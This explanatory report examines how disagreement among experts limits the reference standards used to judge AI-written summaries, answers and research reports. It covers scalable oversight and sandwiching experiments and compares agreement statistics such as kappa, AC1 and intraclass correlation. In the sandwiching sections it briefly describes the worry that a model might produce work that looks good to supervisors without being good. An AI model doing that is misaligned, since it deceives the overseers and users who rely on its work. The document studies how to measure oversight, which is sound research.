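# Expert disagreement as a limit on ground truth for open-ended AI work

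## Why experiments on judging AI work need a reference standard

Open-ended work, such as a research report, a summary, a story or a code review, can take many acceptable forms and has no answer key. AI systems now produce a great deal of it, and researchers study how well people and other AI systems can judge it. To score these judges, researchers need something to compare their verdicts with, and without an answer key they use the verdicts of human experts. But experts often disagree, so a judge who agrees with one may contradict another, and the judge's score then depends on which experts the researchers happened to ask.

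Two experts in the same field can read the same pair of answers and prefer different ones. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. People had written some of the answers, and GPT-3, a language model of the time, had written others. One question asked how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer B compared this to two ocean waves that collide and form a new pattern. One physics expert objected that ocean waves are transverse (the water moves across the direction of travel) while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves along it), and chose answer A for its overall accuracy. A second physics expert chose B because the ocean comparison made the explanation easier to understand.

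Reports by AI systems raise the same difficulty, and they are longer and more expensive to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) gave experts three reports that different AI systems had written on one computer science question, and asked them to award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set, which took 45 to 50 minutes on average. Suppose the two experts prefer different reports, and an assisted non-expert, who has no training in the field but can question an AI assistant while she reads, prefers the one to which the first expert gave gold. Her choice is right by the first expert's verdict and wrong by the second's. Researchers who want to know whether the AI's help made her a better judge have to mark it one way or the other.

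### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

That third reader matters because of a problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems whose work is hard for the supervisor to check. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and a rater who cannot tell a sound report from one that merely sounds right will reward the wrong one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of scarce human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The 2026 paper reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company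 using scalable oversight methods in production. The evidence for these methods therefore comes mostly from experiments, and it can be no more reliable than the scoring those experiments use.

Experiments on judging AI work are hard to score, because if nobody can check a system's work, nobody can tell whether a method for checking it has succeeded. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this. Her starting example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. The problem was how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know that they had. She was interested in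 tasks she called "fuzzy", for which no simple program can supply an adequate training signal, such as summarizing, giving advice and writing stories. Go is not fuzzy, because its rules determine who has won.

Cotra's proposal, sandwiching, uses ordinary differences in human expertise to stand in for the gap between people and a superhuman system. Researchers pick a fuzzy task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as software engineers can. In another, people who know very little economics or physics try to match experts at training a model to write long answers in those subjects. In a third, people who know only one of two languages try to match bilingual people at training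 a model to translate between them. The aids she suggested were models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting a problem among many people, and better training for the human workers.

Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental protocol with three parties. The expert evaluators know everything they need to oversee the task and try in good faith to do so. The model has most or all of that knowledge too, but nobody can count on it to use the knowledge as asked. The non-expert participants understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they can't reliably do the task or supervise a model that does it.

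1. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model with some oversight technique, for instance by questioning it or by having two copies of it debate.
2. They revise their approach until they are convinced that the model now performs well. Throughout, they may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
3. The experts come in and review what the model does. They compare it with a model that they have supervised carefully themselves.
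4. The researchers adjust the technique and run the cycle again. At the end they reach a verdict on whether techniques of this kind suffice for the task and, if not, how often they fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

The ban on expert help in step 2 is central to the design, because people who supervise a system that is better than every human will have no expert to consult. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training process must exclude experts and all data from them, and wrote that she should have emphasized this more. In a sandwiching experiment, experts check for mistakes while mistakes still do little harm, but the eventual aim is a technique that people can trust on the first attempt without experts.

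The result then depends heavily on the experts' verdict in step 3. Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone can give the model. In the discussion of Cotra's post, the commenter who wanted experts kept out of training also argued that the most likely failure of the approach was work that looks good to human supervisors without being good. Cotra broadly agreed that this is a major problem. Experts are human supervisors too, so the problem also applies to them. The same discussion includes a comparison with contracts. A business owner knows what she wants but little about law, while her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. The "expert" in this sandwich would be a business owner who also knows contract law. The comparison was meant to show how hard the problem is, but it also suggests why experts might disagree, since two business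 owners who both know the law perfectly well may still want different contracts.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. A non-expert tries to steer a model that writes a software requirements document, and success is measured by the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision. If two experts would steer the model toward different documents, there are two gaps to report, and a method could narrow one while widening the other.

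### The first test, and why disagreement did not arise in it

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also ran the first experiment along these lines, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice exams from high-school to professional level, and much of it needs specialized knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers allowed five minutes per question, which made capable readers non-experts for the test. A commenter on Cotra's post also recommended using a time limit this way.

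Ten people took part, five for each set. They chatted with a language model in any way they liked, chose one of four answers and stated how confident they were. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it, so that any benefit from practice would raise the unaided scores. The researchers also tested the model alone, prompting it in several ways. They excluded one participant from each group, because these two did far better unaided than the others in their groups, and better than the model, so they were not really non-experts.

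The paper describes several ways the experiment departed from full sandwiching. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. The screen showed them the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A supervisor facing a truly open problem would get no such feedback. The most important difference for this report is that the experiment had no expert evaluators. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could score each choice against the key. People with the model's help outscored both the model alone and people alone.

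That score doesn't depend on who does the marking, because the key gives one letter per question. Keys can contain mistakes, and the researchers found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots, the most systematic of which the benchmark's maintainers corrected. People could recognize and fix those errors, but it is hard to see what the equivalent fix would be for the two physicists' disagreement. Bowman and colleagues call unambiguous multiple-choice questions a controlled and relatively unrealistic setting, but defend them as a sensible place to begin, which seems fair for a first demonstration. Still, such questions leave out the kind of task for which Cotra made her proposal. One of her three examples is a long answer in physics, and the loudspeaker question shows that experts may disagree about how to mark one.

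### What experts can stand in for

When experts replace the answer key, their verdicts become the *reference standard*, meaning the judgments, true or not, against which researchers score other judges. The letters in the MMLU key are one reference standard, and the majority vote of three experts on which report is better is another. *Ground truth* is the correct judgment itself, if there is one. There is a ground truth about whether a cited article contains the figure that a report takes from it, and anyone with the article can check. There may be none about whether the ocean-wave answer is better than its rival, at least until someone says who the answer is for. Researchers use a reference standard in place of ground truth, and they may not notice when it is a poor substitute.

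*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgments, or independent judgments by different people, agree. An editor who ranks two summaries the same way on Monday and Friday is reliable, and two editors who rank them the same way without conferring are reliable as a pair. *Validity* is how well a judgment reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A grader who always prefers the longer of two reports is perfectly reliable, but the grades are nearly worthless as a measure of accuracy.

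Agreement between experts is evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence of validity. If two programmers review the same change to a program and both miss a security flaw, they may agree to approve it and both be wrong. If one of them had spotted the flaw, they would have disagreed, but one would have been right. Shared mistakes are especially awkward for research on oversight, because a non-expert who finds the flaw with an AI's help has done what the researchers hope for, yet her verdict counts as an error under the reference standard.

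Experts can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Xu and colleagues insist that a split between their experts does not mean that one of them failed to evaluate the answers properly. Both physicists had a defensible reason, and they weighted accuracy and ease of understanding differently. An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this kind of split from one in which an expert overlooked something. More careful reading may fix an oversight, but it will not settle which quality a good answer should put first.

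Flaws in the reference standard also limit how high a score can go. The *ceiling* is the highest score a perfect judge could expect against a given reference standard. Suppose that ground truth exists for 100 comparisons between two reports, and that the experts' verdict is wrong on 15 of them. A judge who gets all 100 right will match the experts on only 85, for a measured accuracy of 85%. Some researchers use the word more loosely for a related but different quantity, the rate at which experts agree with one another. For example, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats that rate as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from the experts' preferences.

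Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of AI research reports and had three people with at least a master's degree judge each pair independently. Any two judges of a pair preferred the same report 71.4% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation agreed with one another 71% of the time, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each piece of work. Other studies report higher and lower rates, but about 70% is a reasonable starting point. Two people choosing between two reports at random would agree half the time.

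If one expert's verdicts are the reference standard, a second expert with the same qualifications will score about 70%. That would be a mediocre mark on an exam with an answer key, but here it reflects how often experts agree with one another. What, then, can an experiment show about an AI judge, or about a non-expert with an AI's help?

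## How agreement between experts is measured

Lv and colleagues found 71.4% agreement between experts on research reports, but this figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance. Several coefficients make this correction in different ways, and their results can differ greatly. For one set of expert judgments about scientific peer reviews, one common coefficient is 0.12 and another is 0.81.

### Raw agreement and unanimity

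*Raw pairwise agreement* is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. The statistics tutorial *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which obstetricians read 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and call each one normal or abnormal. Two of them agree that 6 recordings are abnormal and 11 are normal, but differ on the other 3. Their raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

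With three or more experts, "agreement" could mean that all of them give the same verdict or only that most do. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, researchers usually avoid the choice by averaging agreement over every pair of experts. Below, *a* is that average. The *unanimous rate*, *U*, is the share of items on which every expert gives the same verdict.

The unanimous rate usually falls as a panel grows, even if the new experts are as good as the old ones. If people toss coins, any two of them will match half the time, but three will all match only a quarter of the time and five only one time in 16. The rate also tends to fall when the experts have more options. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images, answering "A", "B" or "tie", and all five agreed on 42.4% of pairs. When they scored single images from 1 to 5, all five gave the same score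 to only 5.7%. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences over the same 612 pairs, and all five agreed on 28.7%. Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but much of the original gap came from the number of options and from measuring agreement on single images instead of pairs.

### What a third expert adds

Suppose that three experts each choose the better of two reports, with no ties allowed. If all three choose the same report, all three pairs of experts agree. If they split two to one, exactly one pair out of three agrees. Average pairwise agreement is therefore

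*a* = *U* + (1 − *U*)/3

and rearranging this gives

*U* = (3*a* − 1)/2

Lv and colleagues used three experts and a forced choice, so their data can be used to check the formula. With pairwise agreement of 71.4%, the formula predicts that all three experts will agree in 57.1% of cases, and the paper reports 57.8%. The small difference may be because the paper's guidelines allow for a fourth judge on some pairs.

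When a paper reports both figures, the second adds no evidence about its experts, because it follows from the first by arithmetic. A majority isn't evidence either, since three people choosing between two reports always produce one, even if they toss coins.

A bigger problem is that three verdicts per item can't show how disagreement is spread across the items. In one collection of report pairs, for example, every pair might be moderately hard, with about 83% of all experts preferring the same report. In another, all experts might agree on 43% of the pairs and be evenly divided on the rest. Three experts drawn at random would show about 71% pairwise agreement and 57% unanimity in both collections. With five experts per pair, the difference would begin to appear, because they would split three to two on about 20% of the pairs in the first collection and 36% in the second.

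### Correcting for chance

Two experts who never opened the reports would still agree some of the time. Kappa coefficients compare the observed agreement *a* with the agreement *e* that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

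It is difficult to decide what *e* should be. The simplest assumption is that chance means tossing a fair coin. With two labels, this makes *e* 0.5 and kappa 2*a* − 1, or 0.70 for the two obstetricians. *Cohen's kappa*, the usual version for two experts, instead bases *e* on how often each expert uses each label. One obstetrician called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the recordings, so Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. The obstetricians disagreed on 15% of the recordings, about a third of the 48% expected by chance.

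*Fleiss's kappa* extends the calculation to three or more experts. It uses average pairwise agreement as *a* and calculates *e* from all the experts' pooled label frequencies. Every item needs the same number of verdicts, but they can come from different people, which suits a study like that of Lv and colleagues, where 16 experts took turns. Their interface also shuffled the order of the two reports, so experts should have chosen "Report 1" and "Report 2" about half the time each. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and the raw agreement rate of 0.714 gives 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428, the Fleiss's kappa in the paper. For a forced choice between two shuffled outputs, kappa is therefore the raw rate rescaled and adds no information.

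*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, and it can treat near misses as smaller disagreements, so that a 1 and a 2 on a five-point scale count as closer than a 1 and a 4. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace a human one, uses alpha because this measure can handle several judges and gaps in the data. When two people apply unordered labels and no verdicts are missing, alpha is roughly equal to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, treats them as identical in this case. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that the two can differ slightly because alpha uses pooled label frequencies and a correction for small samples.

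The *intraclass correlation*, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters or random noise. Its value depends on whether researchers report the reliability of one expert's score or of an average of several. If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three such experts' scores has a reliability of 0.75, because their individual quirks partly cancel. The value also depends on whether researchers count a harsh grader as disagreeing. If one editor scores every story exactly two points lower than another does, they rank the stories identically but never give the same score. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that nobody can interpret an intraclass correlation unless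 the researchers state these choices.

All these coefficients measure reliability, not validity. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that they were never meant to detect systematic errors.

### High agreement with a low kappa

When nearly every item receives the same label, raw agreement can be high even though kappa is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), two scientists independently marked each of 568 criticisms as correct or not correct. The criticisms came from human reviewers' reports on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.12.

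The gap between 0.847 and 0.12 is due to chance agreement. Putting both numbers into the formula for kappa and solving for *e* gives a chance agreement of about 0.83. It is that high because the scientists marked nearly all the criticisms correct, about 90% of them if both were equally lenient. Two people who each marked a random 90% of the items correct would agree on more than four in five. The scientists beat chance by only about 2 percentage points out of a possible 17, which gives a kappa of 0.12.

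Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it becomes a risk when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, which is a surprisingly low threshold. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an extreme example in which kappa is negative even though the raters agree on most items.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, *AC1*, that avoids the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different *e*. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term can reach 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. AC1 counts agreement as chance only when a rater guesses and happens to match the other. For two labels, *e* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of items marked correct, so *e* is small when one label dominates. For the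 568 criticisms, *e* is about 0.17 and AC1 is 0.81.

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main coefficient because their labels are so lopsided. This is defensible, but AC1 can be high even when experts are careless. Suppose one scientist marked every criticism correct without reading it and a second marked 90% of them correct. They would agree 90% of the time, and their AC1 would be about 0.89, higher than the real scientists', but their Cohen's kappa would be 0.

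The underlying counts are more informative than either coefficient. If we again assume that both scientists were equally lenient, we can estimate from the published figures that both accepted about 470 of the criticisms, both rejected about 11, and they disagreed on the other 87. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about one time in five. Vanbelle and colleagues call this *specific agreement* and recommend it when one label is rare. For criticisms written by AI reviewers, raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47, and specific agreement on rejections, estimated the same way, was about one in two. An experiment on whether assisted non-experts can spot mistaken criticisms would need experts who agree on which ones are mistaken, so the low kappa on human criticisms is a better guide for that purpose than the high AC1.

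### Single items and whole systems

The measures so far concern *item-level agreement*, which is how often judges give the same verdict on the same report, summary or criticism. *System-level agreement*, which is usually much higher, is how much judges agree on which AI system is better overall after averaging each judge's verdicts over many tasks.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) includes an item-level measure. It compares reports from four systems on each of 50 tasks, which gives six pairs per task, and counts how often an automated judge prefers the same report in a pair as the human experts do. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reports agreement at both the item and system levels. An AI judge with a simple prompt matched the majority of three experts on only 61.2% of report pairs, but the judge's and experts' average scores for each system had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect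 linear match.

Experts can often disagree on single tasks and still agree on which system is better overall. Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, and each expert independently has a 60% chance of preferring A's report on any task. Two experts will then agree on a single task only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Over 100 tasks, though, each expert has about a 97% chance of preferring A's report more often than B's. Averaging over many tasks removes this random variation, but not the effect of a preference the experts share. If they all like long reports, the system that writes the longest ones may win both on single tasks and overall.

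System-level agreement may be enough for a company choosing between two systems. But it is weak evidence of whether a judge can tell if an individual report is good, which is the ability sandwiching experiments are designed to improve.

### Verbal labels and comparisons between tasks

Papers often describe coefficients in words, usually using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on the consequences of disagreement. The experts in the study by Lv and colleagues show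 "moderate" agreement on this scale, which here means that two of them prefer different reports in 29% of pairs.

The labels become more misleading when researchers apply them to other coefficients. Kim and colleagues use the 1977 scale for both kappa and AC1, so agreement on the same 568 criticisms is "slight" by one coefficient and "almost perfect" by the other. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. They also say that kappas from different studies can't be compared or ranked except in broad terms, because kappa depends so heavily on the data.

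Raw agreement and kappa can rank two kinds of judgment in opposite orders, even within one study. The scientists in the peer-review study also rated the significance of each criticism on three levels. For human reviewers' criticisms, they agreed on only 60.2% of significance ratings, compared with 84.7% of correctness ratings, but kappa was almost three times as high for significance, at 0.34. The significance ratings were spread more evenly over the levels, so chance agreement was lower, at about 0.40.

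Agreement also depends on which items the experts compare, and no coefficient corrects for this. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because their model would have learned little from pairs with an obvious winner. The same experts would probably have agreed far more often if they had compared good reports with bad ones. Raw agreement rates from forced choices between two shuffled outputs are the easiest to compare across studies, because chance agreement is always about 50%, but a difference of a few points may still reflect how close in quality the outputs were.

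## Agreement on summaries and long-form answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of AI summaries that used forced choices, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained models similar to GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They hired labelers to read each post and choose the better of two summaries. The researchers set the standard: a good summary would faithfully convey the post to someone who had not read it. They also judged some of the pairs themselves to check the labelers' work.

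The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries from one of the models, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The standard errors are 4 and 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Although the researchers had defined the task, they disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the pairs, excluding those on which either judge had no preference.

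Agreement also depended on how similar the summaries were. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after training on human feedback, and about 80% when one came from a less thoroughly trained model and the other from the person who wrote the post. After discussing a pair, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their verdicts were no longer independent.

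In one of the harder posts, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A mentioned both the dresses and her problems with the bridal party, but said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not quite written. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers ranked "essence" above accuracy in their instructions but gave no fixed rule for trading one against the other.

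Agreement was much lower in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where researchers and labelers picked the same summary of a Reddit post only 38% of the time. But they were choosing from four summaries, so random choices would have matched 25% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.17, compared with 0.54 between labelers and researchers in the 2020 study. In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, which probably helped, although the models and the posts had also changed.

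### Scores for whole summaries and for single clauses

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries that 16 models had written of 100 news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. All three experts had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

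Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd workers, so the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more. However, their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. They seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and applied it to all four scales. For example, one summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row but contained no factual errors. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

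The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. For the second round, the researchers let the experts see each other's scores and asked them to reconsider any of their own that were far from the rest. The researchers recognized that this could pull scores toward the average and urged the experts to remain critical. But moving an outlying score closer to the rest raises alpha whether or not the new score is better, so the first-round figure is the better measure of independent agreement.

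Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested whether asking smaller questions would improve agreement on long summaries. At the time, only 12 of 44 papers in which people had evaluated such summaries reported agreement. The researchers used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, most a little over 200 words long, and asked only about faithfulness, meaning whether the source supported what the summary said. Three freelancers with relevant professional experience scored each summary as a whole. Three also marked every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses.

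When raters scored whole summaries of stories on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between them was 18.5. It fell to 6.8 when they judged individual clauses. For biomedical summaries, the same change reduced it from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases.

But scores based on many small judgments vary less even if the raters agree only by chance. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and three raters judge each clause independently without reading it, with a 90% chance of marking it faithful. The standard deviation of their scores will be about 100 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 points, almost exactly the figure for the story summaries. Real raters presumably did much better, but the narrower spread doesn't prove it, because two people can give a summary the same score while objecting to different clauses.

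In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, the researchers altered 50 clauses from human-written story summaries, for instance by adding a negation, and left another 50 unchanged. Raters correctly judged whether a clause was faithful 93% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71. The researchers knew the ground truth because they had planted the errors, but mistakes that a model makes on its own may be harder to spot.

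### Newer measurements on clinical summaries

Medical researchers have since measured agreement on AI summaries that doctors might use. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, seven residents (doctors in specialist training) rated summaries of 31 phone calls about moving heart-attack patients between hospitals. Two residents scored each summary on eight aspects of quality. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.19. Kappa for individual pairs of residents ranged from −0.23 to 1, but each resident rated only eight or nine summaries, so any two had few in common and their kappa could vary widely by chance.

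Agreement among the same raters can vary widely with the question they are asked. For *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians with an average of almost 12 years' experience rated AI summaries of patients' health data. The intraclass correlation was 0.653 for relevance, 0.478 for use of context, 0.416 for harm and 0.387 for personalization. It was −0.088 for whether the summary's reasoning was justifiable, which means no agreement.

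These figures describe the reliability of the four physicians' average score. If *R* is the reliability of an average of *k* scores, the reliability of one score is *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). For a single physician, this gives about 0.32 for relevance and 0.15 for harm. One of these physicians' scores would therefore be a very noisy reference standard for harm in an experiment.

The paper attributes the result for justifiability to each physician's own strict threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because constant differences in strictness don't normally affect this type of intraclass correlation. Either the physicians ranked the summaries differently, or the summaries were so similar in justifiability that random variation outweighed the real differences.

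Agreement can also change with the model that produced the work. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated teaching material that AI models had written from medical cases. For one model's textbook summaries, alpha was 0.627 and average pairwise kappa was 0.812. For another model's educational material and multiple-choice questions, alpha was negative. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that more subjective tasks need more detailed guidelines. But agreement on multiple-choice questions was notably higher for the first model, so the type of task was not the only cause.

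Estimates of reliability can be imprecise even with more raters. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons completed 150 comparisons of AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Reliability was moderate on most questions, but the lower bounds of the confidence intervals were 0.28 for overall quality and 0.25 for completeness, even though these figures are for averaged ratings, which are usually more reliable than a single rater's.

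### Long-form answers

The physicists who disagreed about the loudspeaker were among 13 experts whom Xu and colleagues hired to compare answers to Reddit questions. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs, and each judgment took 15 to 30 minutes. Fleiss's kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If chance agreement was 50%, these values correspond to raw agreement of about 70% to 83%. Agreement could not be measured in chemistry, law and technology because each had only one expert.

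The sample is too small to conclude that historians agree more than economists. Each field had only 20 pairs, and economics and physics had only two experts each. Changing one verdict in history or economics would move kappa by about 0.1, which is the entire difference between the two fields. Experts agreed more often when comparing a popular human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with GPT-3's.

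The experts' written reasons help explain the disagreements. Experts mentioned factual accuracy most often, in 36 of 50 sampled reasons, but ease of understanding was most often the deciding factor. The physicists had weighed these two qualities differently.

Researchers can avoid that trade-off by asking only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to 200 medical questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on correctness 84.1% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.612. When the same physicians rated the questions' difficulty, alpha was only 0.208.

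### HealthBench and PRBench

Much more data comes from HealthBench, a test of AI models on health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Each case is a combination of a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. About 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, and none had more than five.

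The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context. Differences in how lenient the physicians were explain very little of this disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's own figure for agreement between physicians, a range of 55% to 75%. This is lower than the 77.5% agreement implied by a disagreement rate of 22.5%, probably because OpenAI's range refers to a different measure, *macro F1*, on which the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme. When two experts apply the same set of labels, the F1 for each label is their specific agreement on it, and macro F1 is the average over the labels.

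Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. If the two physicians on a case were equally lenient, the published figures imply that both marked "met" in about 66% of cases, both marked "not met" in about 12%, and they split on the rest. By this rough estimate, when one physician marked a criterion, the other agreed about 85% of the time if the mark was "met" but only about 51% if it was "not met". These rates of specific agreement give a macro F1 of about 0.68, which is within OpenAI's range. Cohen's kappa is about 0.36.

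Two equally lenient experts who use two labels have a macro F1 of (1 + κ)/2. Macro F1 is therefore 0.5 when they agree no more than chance predicts, so 0.68 indicates weaker agreement than it appears to.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of question in finance and law. Professionals wrote 1,100 tasks for AI models, such as explaining how a bank should keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. For 101 tasks, two experts then marked which criteria the responses of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. Kappa was 0.589 and macro F1 was 0.813, close to the 0.79 that the formula gives.

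An independent expert also reviewed criteria that a colleague had written and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This agreement is easy to confuse with the results above. It shows that the criteria seemed reasonable to a second professional, but not that two professionals would apply them to a response in the same way.

### Do narrower questions raise agreement?

The table lists the questions roughly from broad to narrow. Figures marked "about" are conversions that assume 50% chance agreement, except for HealthBench, where the kappa is the estimate above.

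| Question | Study | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary is better? | Stiennon and colleagues (researchers) | 73% | about 0.46 |
| Which answer is better? | Xu and colleagues | about 70–83% | 0.40–0.65 |
| Is the answer medically correct? | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 84.1% | 0.612 |
| Does the response meet this health criterion? | Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
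| Does the response meet this finance or law criterion? | Akyürek and colleagues | not given | 0.589 |
| Is this clause faithful to the story? | Krishna and colleagues | about 86% | 0.71 |

Giving experts something to check an answer against seems to improve agreement more than narrowing the question alone. Agreement is highest for the clauses, which raters could check against a story. In *SummEval*, experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which call for more personal judgment than factual consistency does. Narrower questions do not consistently produce more agreement. The HealthBench physicians judged one criterion at a time, but their kappa is lower than that of the experts who gave an overall preference. The physicians who rated wearable data also had a narrow question in "justifiable", and they didn't agree on it at all.

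Specific wording may also explain why the finance and law experts agreed more than the physicians. Akyürek and colleagues had professionals write criteria for each task, and told them to cover one point per criterion and include all the information a grader would need. A criterion might give the exact formula a response should state. HealthBench's 34 criteria had to apply across thousands of cases, which left physicians more to interpret. But the two studies also differ in profession, in the models that wrote the responses and in how often responses met the criteria, so wording may not be the main cause.

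The other rows are also hard to compare. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which a judge had no preference, but Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert had a preference and another called a tie. This is partly why their experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs of research reports. The researchers in the 2020 study had developed their standard together, while the experts in the 2023 study were freelancers from different fields.

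A fair test would have the same experts judge the same answers once for overall preference, once against a set of criteria and once for factual errors. *LongEval* comes closest because its raters judged the same summaries both as a whole and clause by clause. But different people did the two tasks for the stories, and the averaging makes the spread of ratings hard to compare between the tasks.

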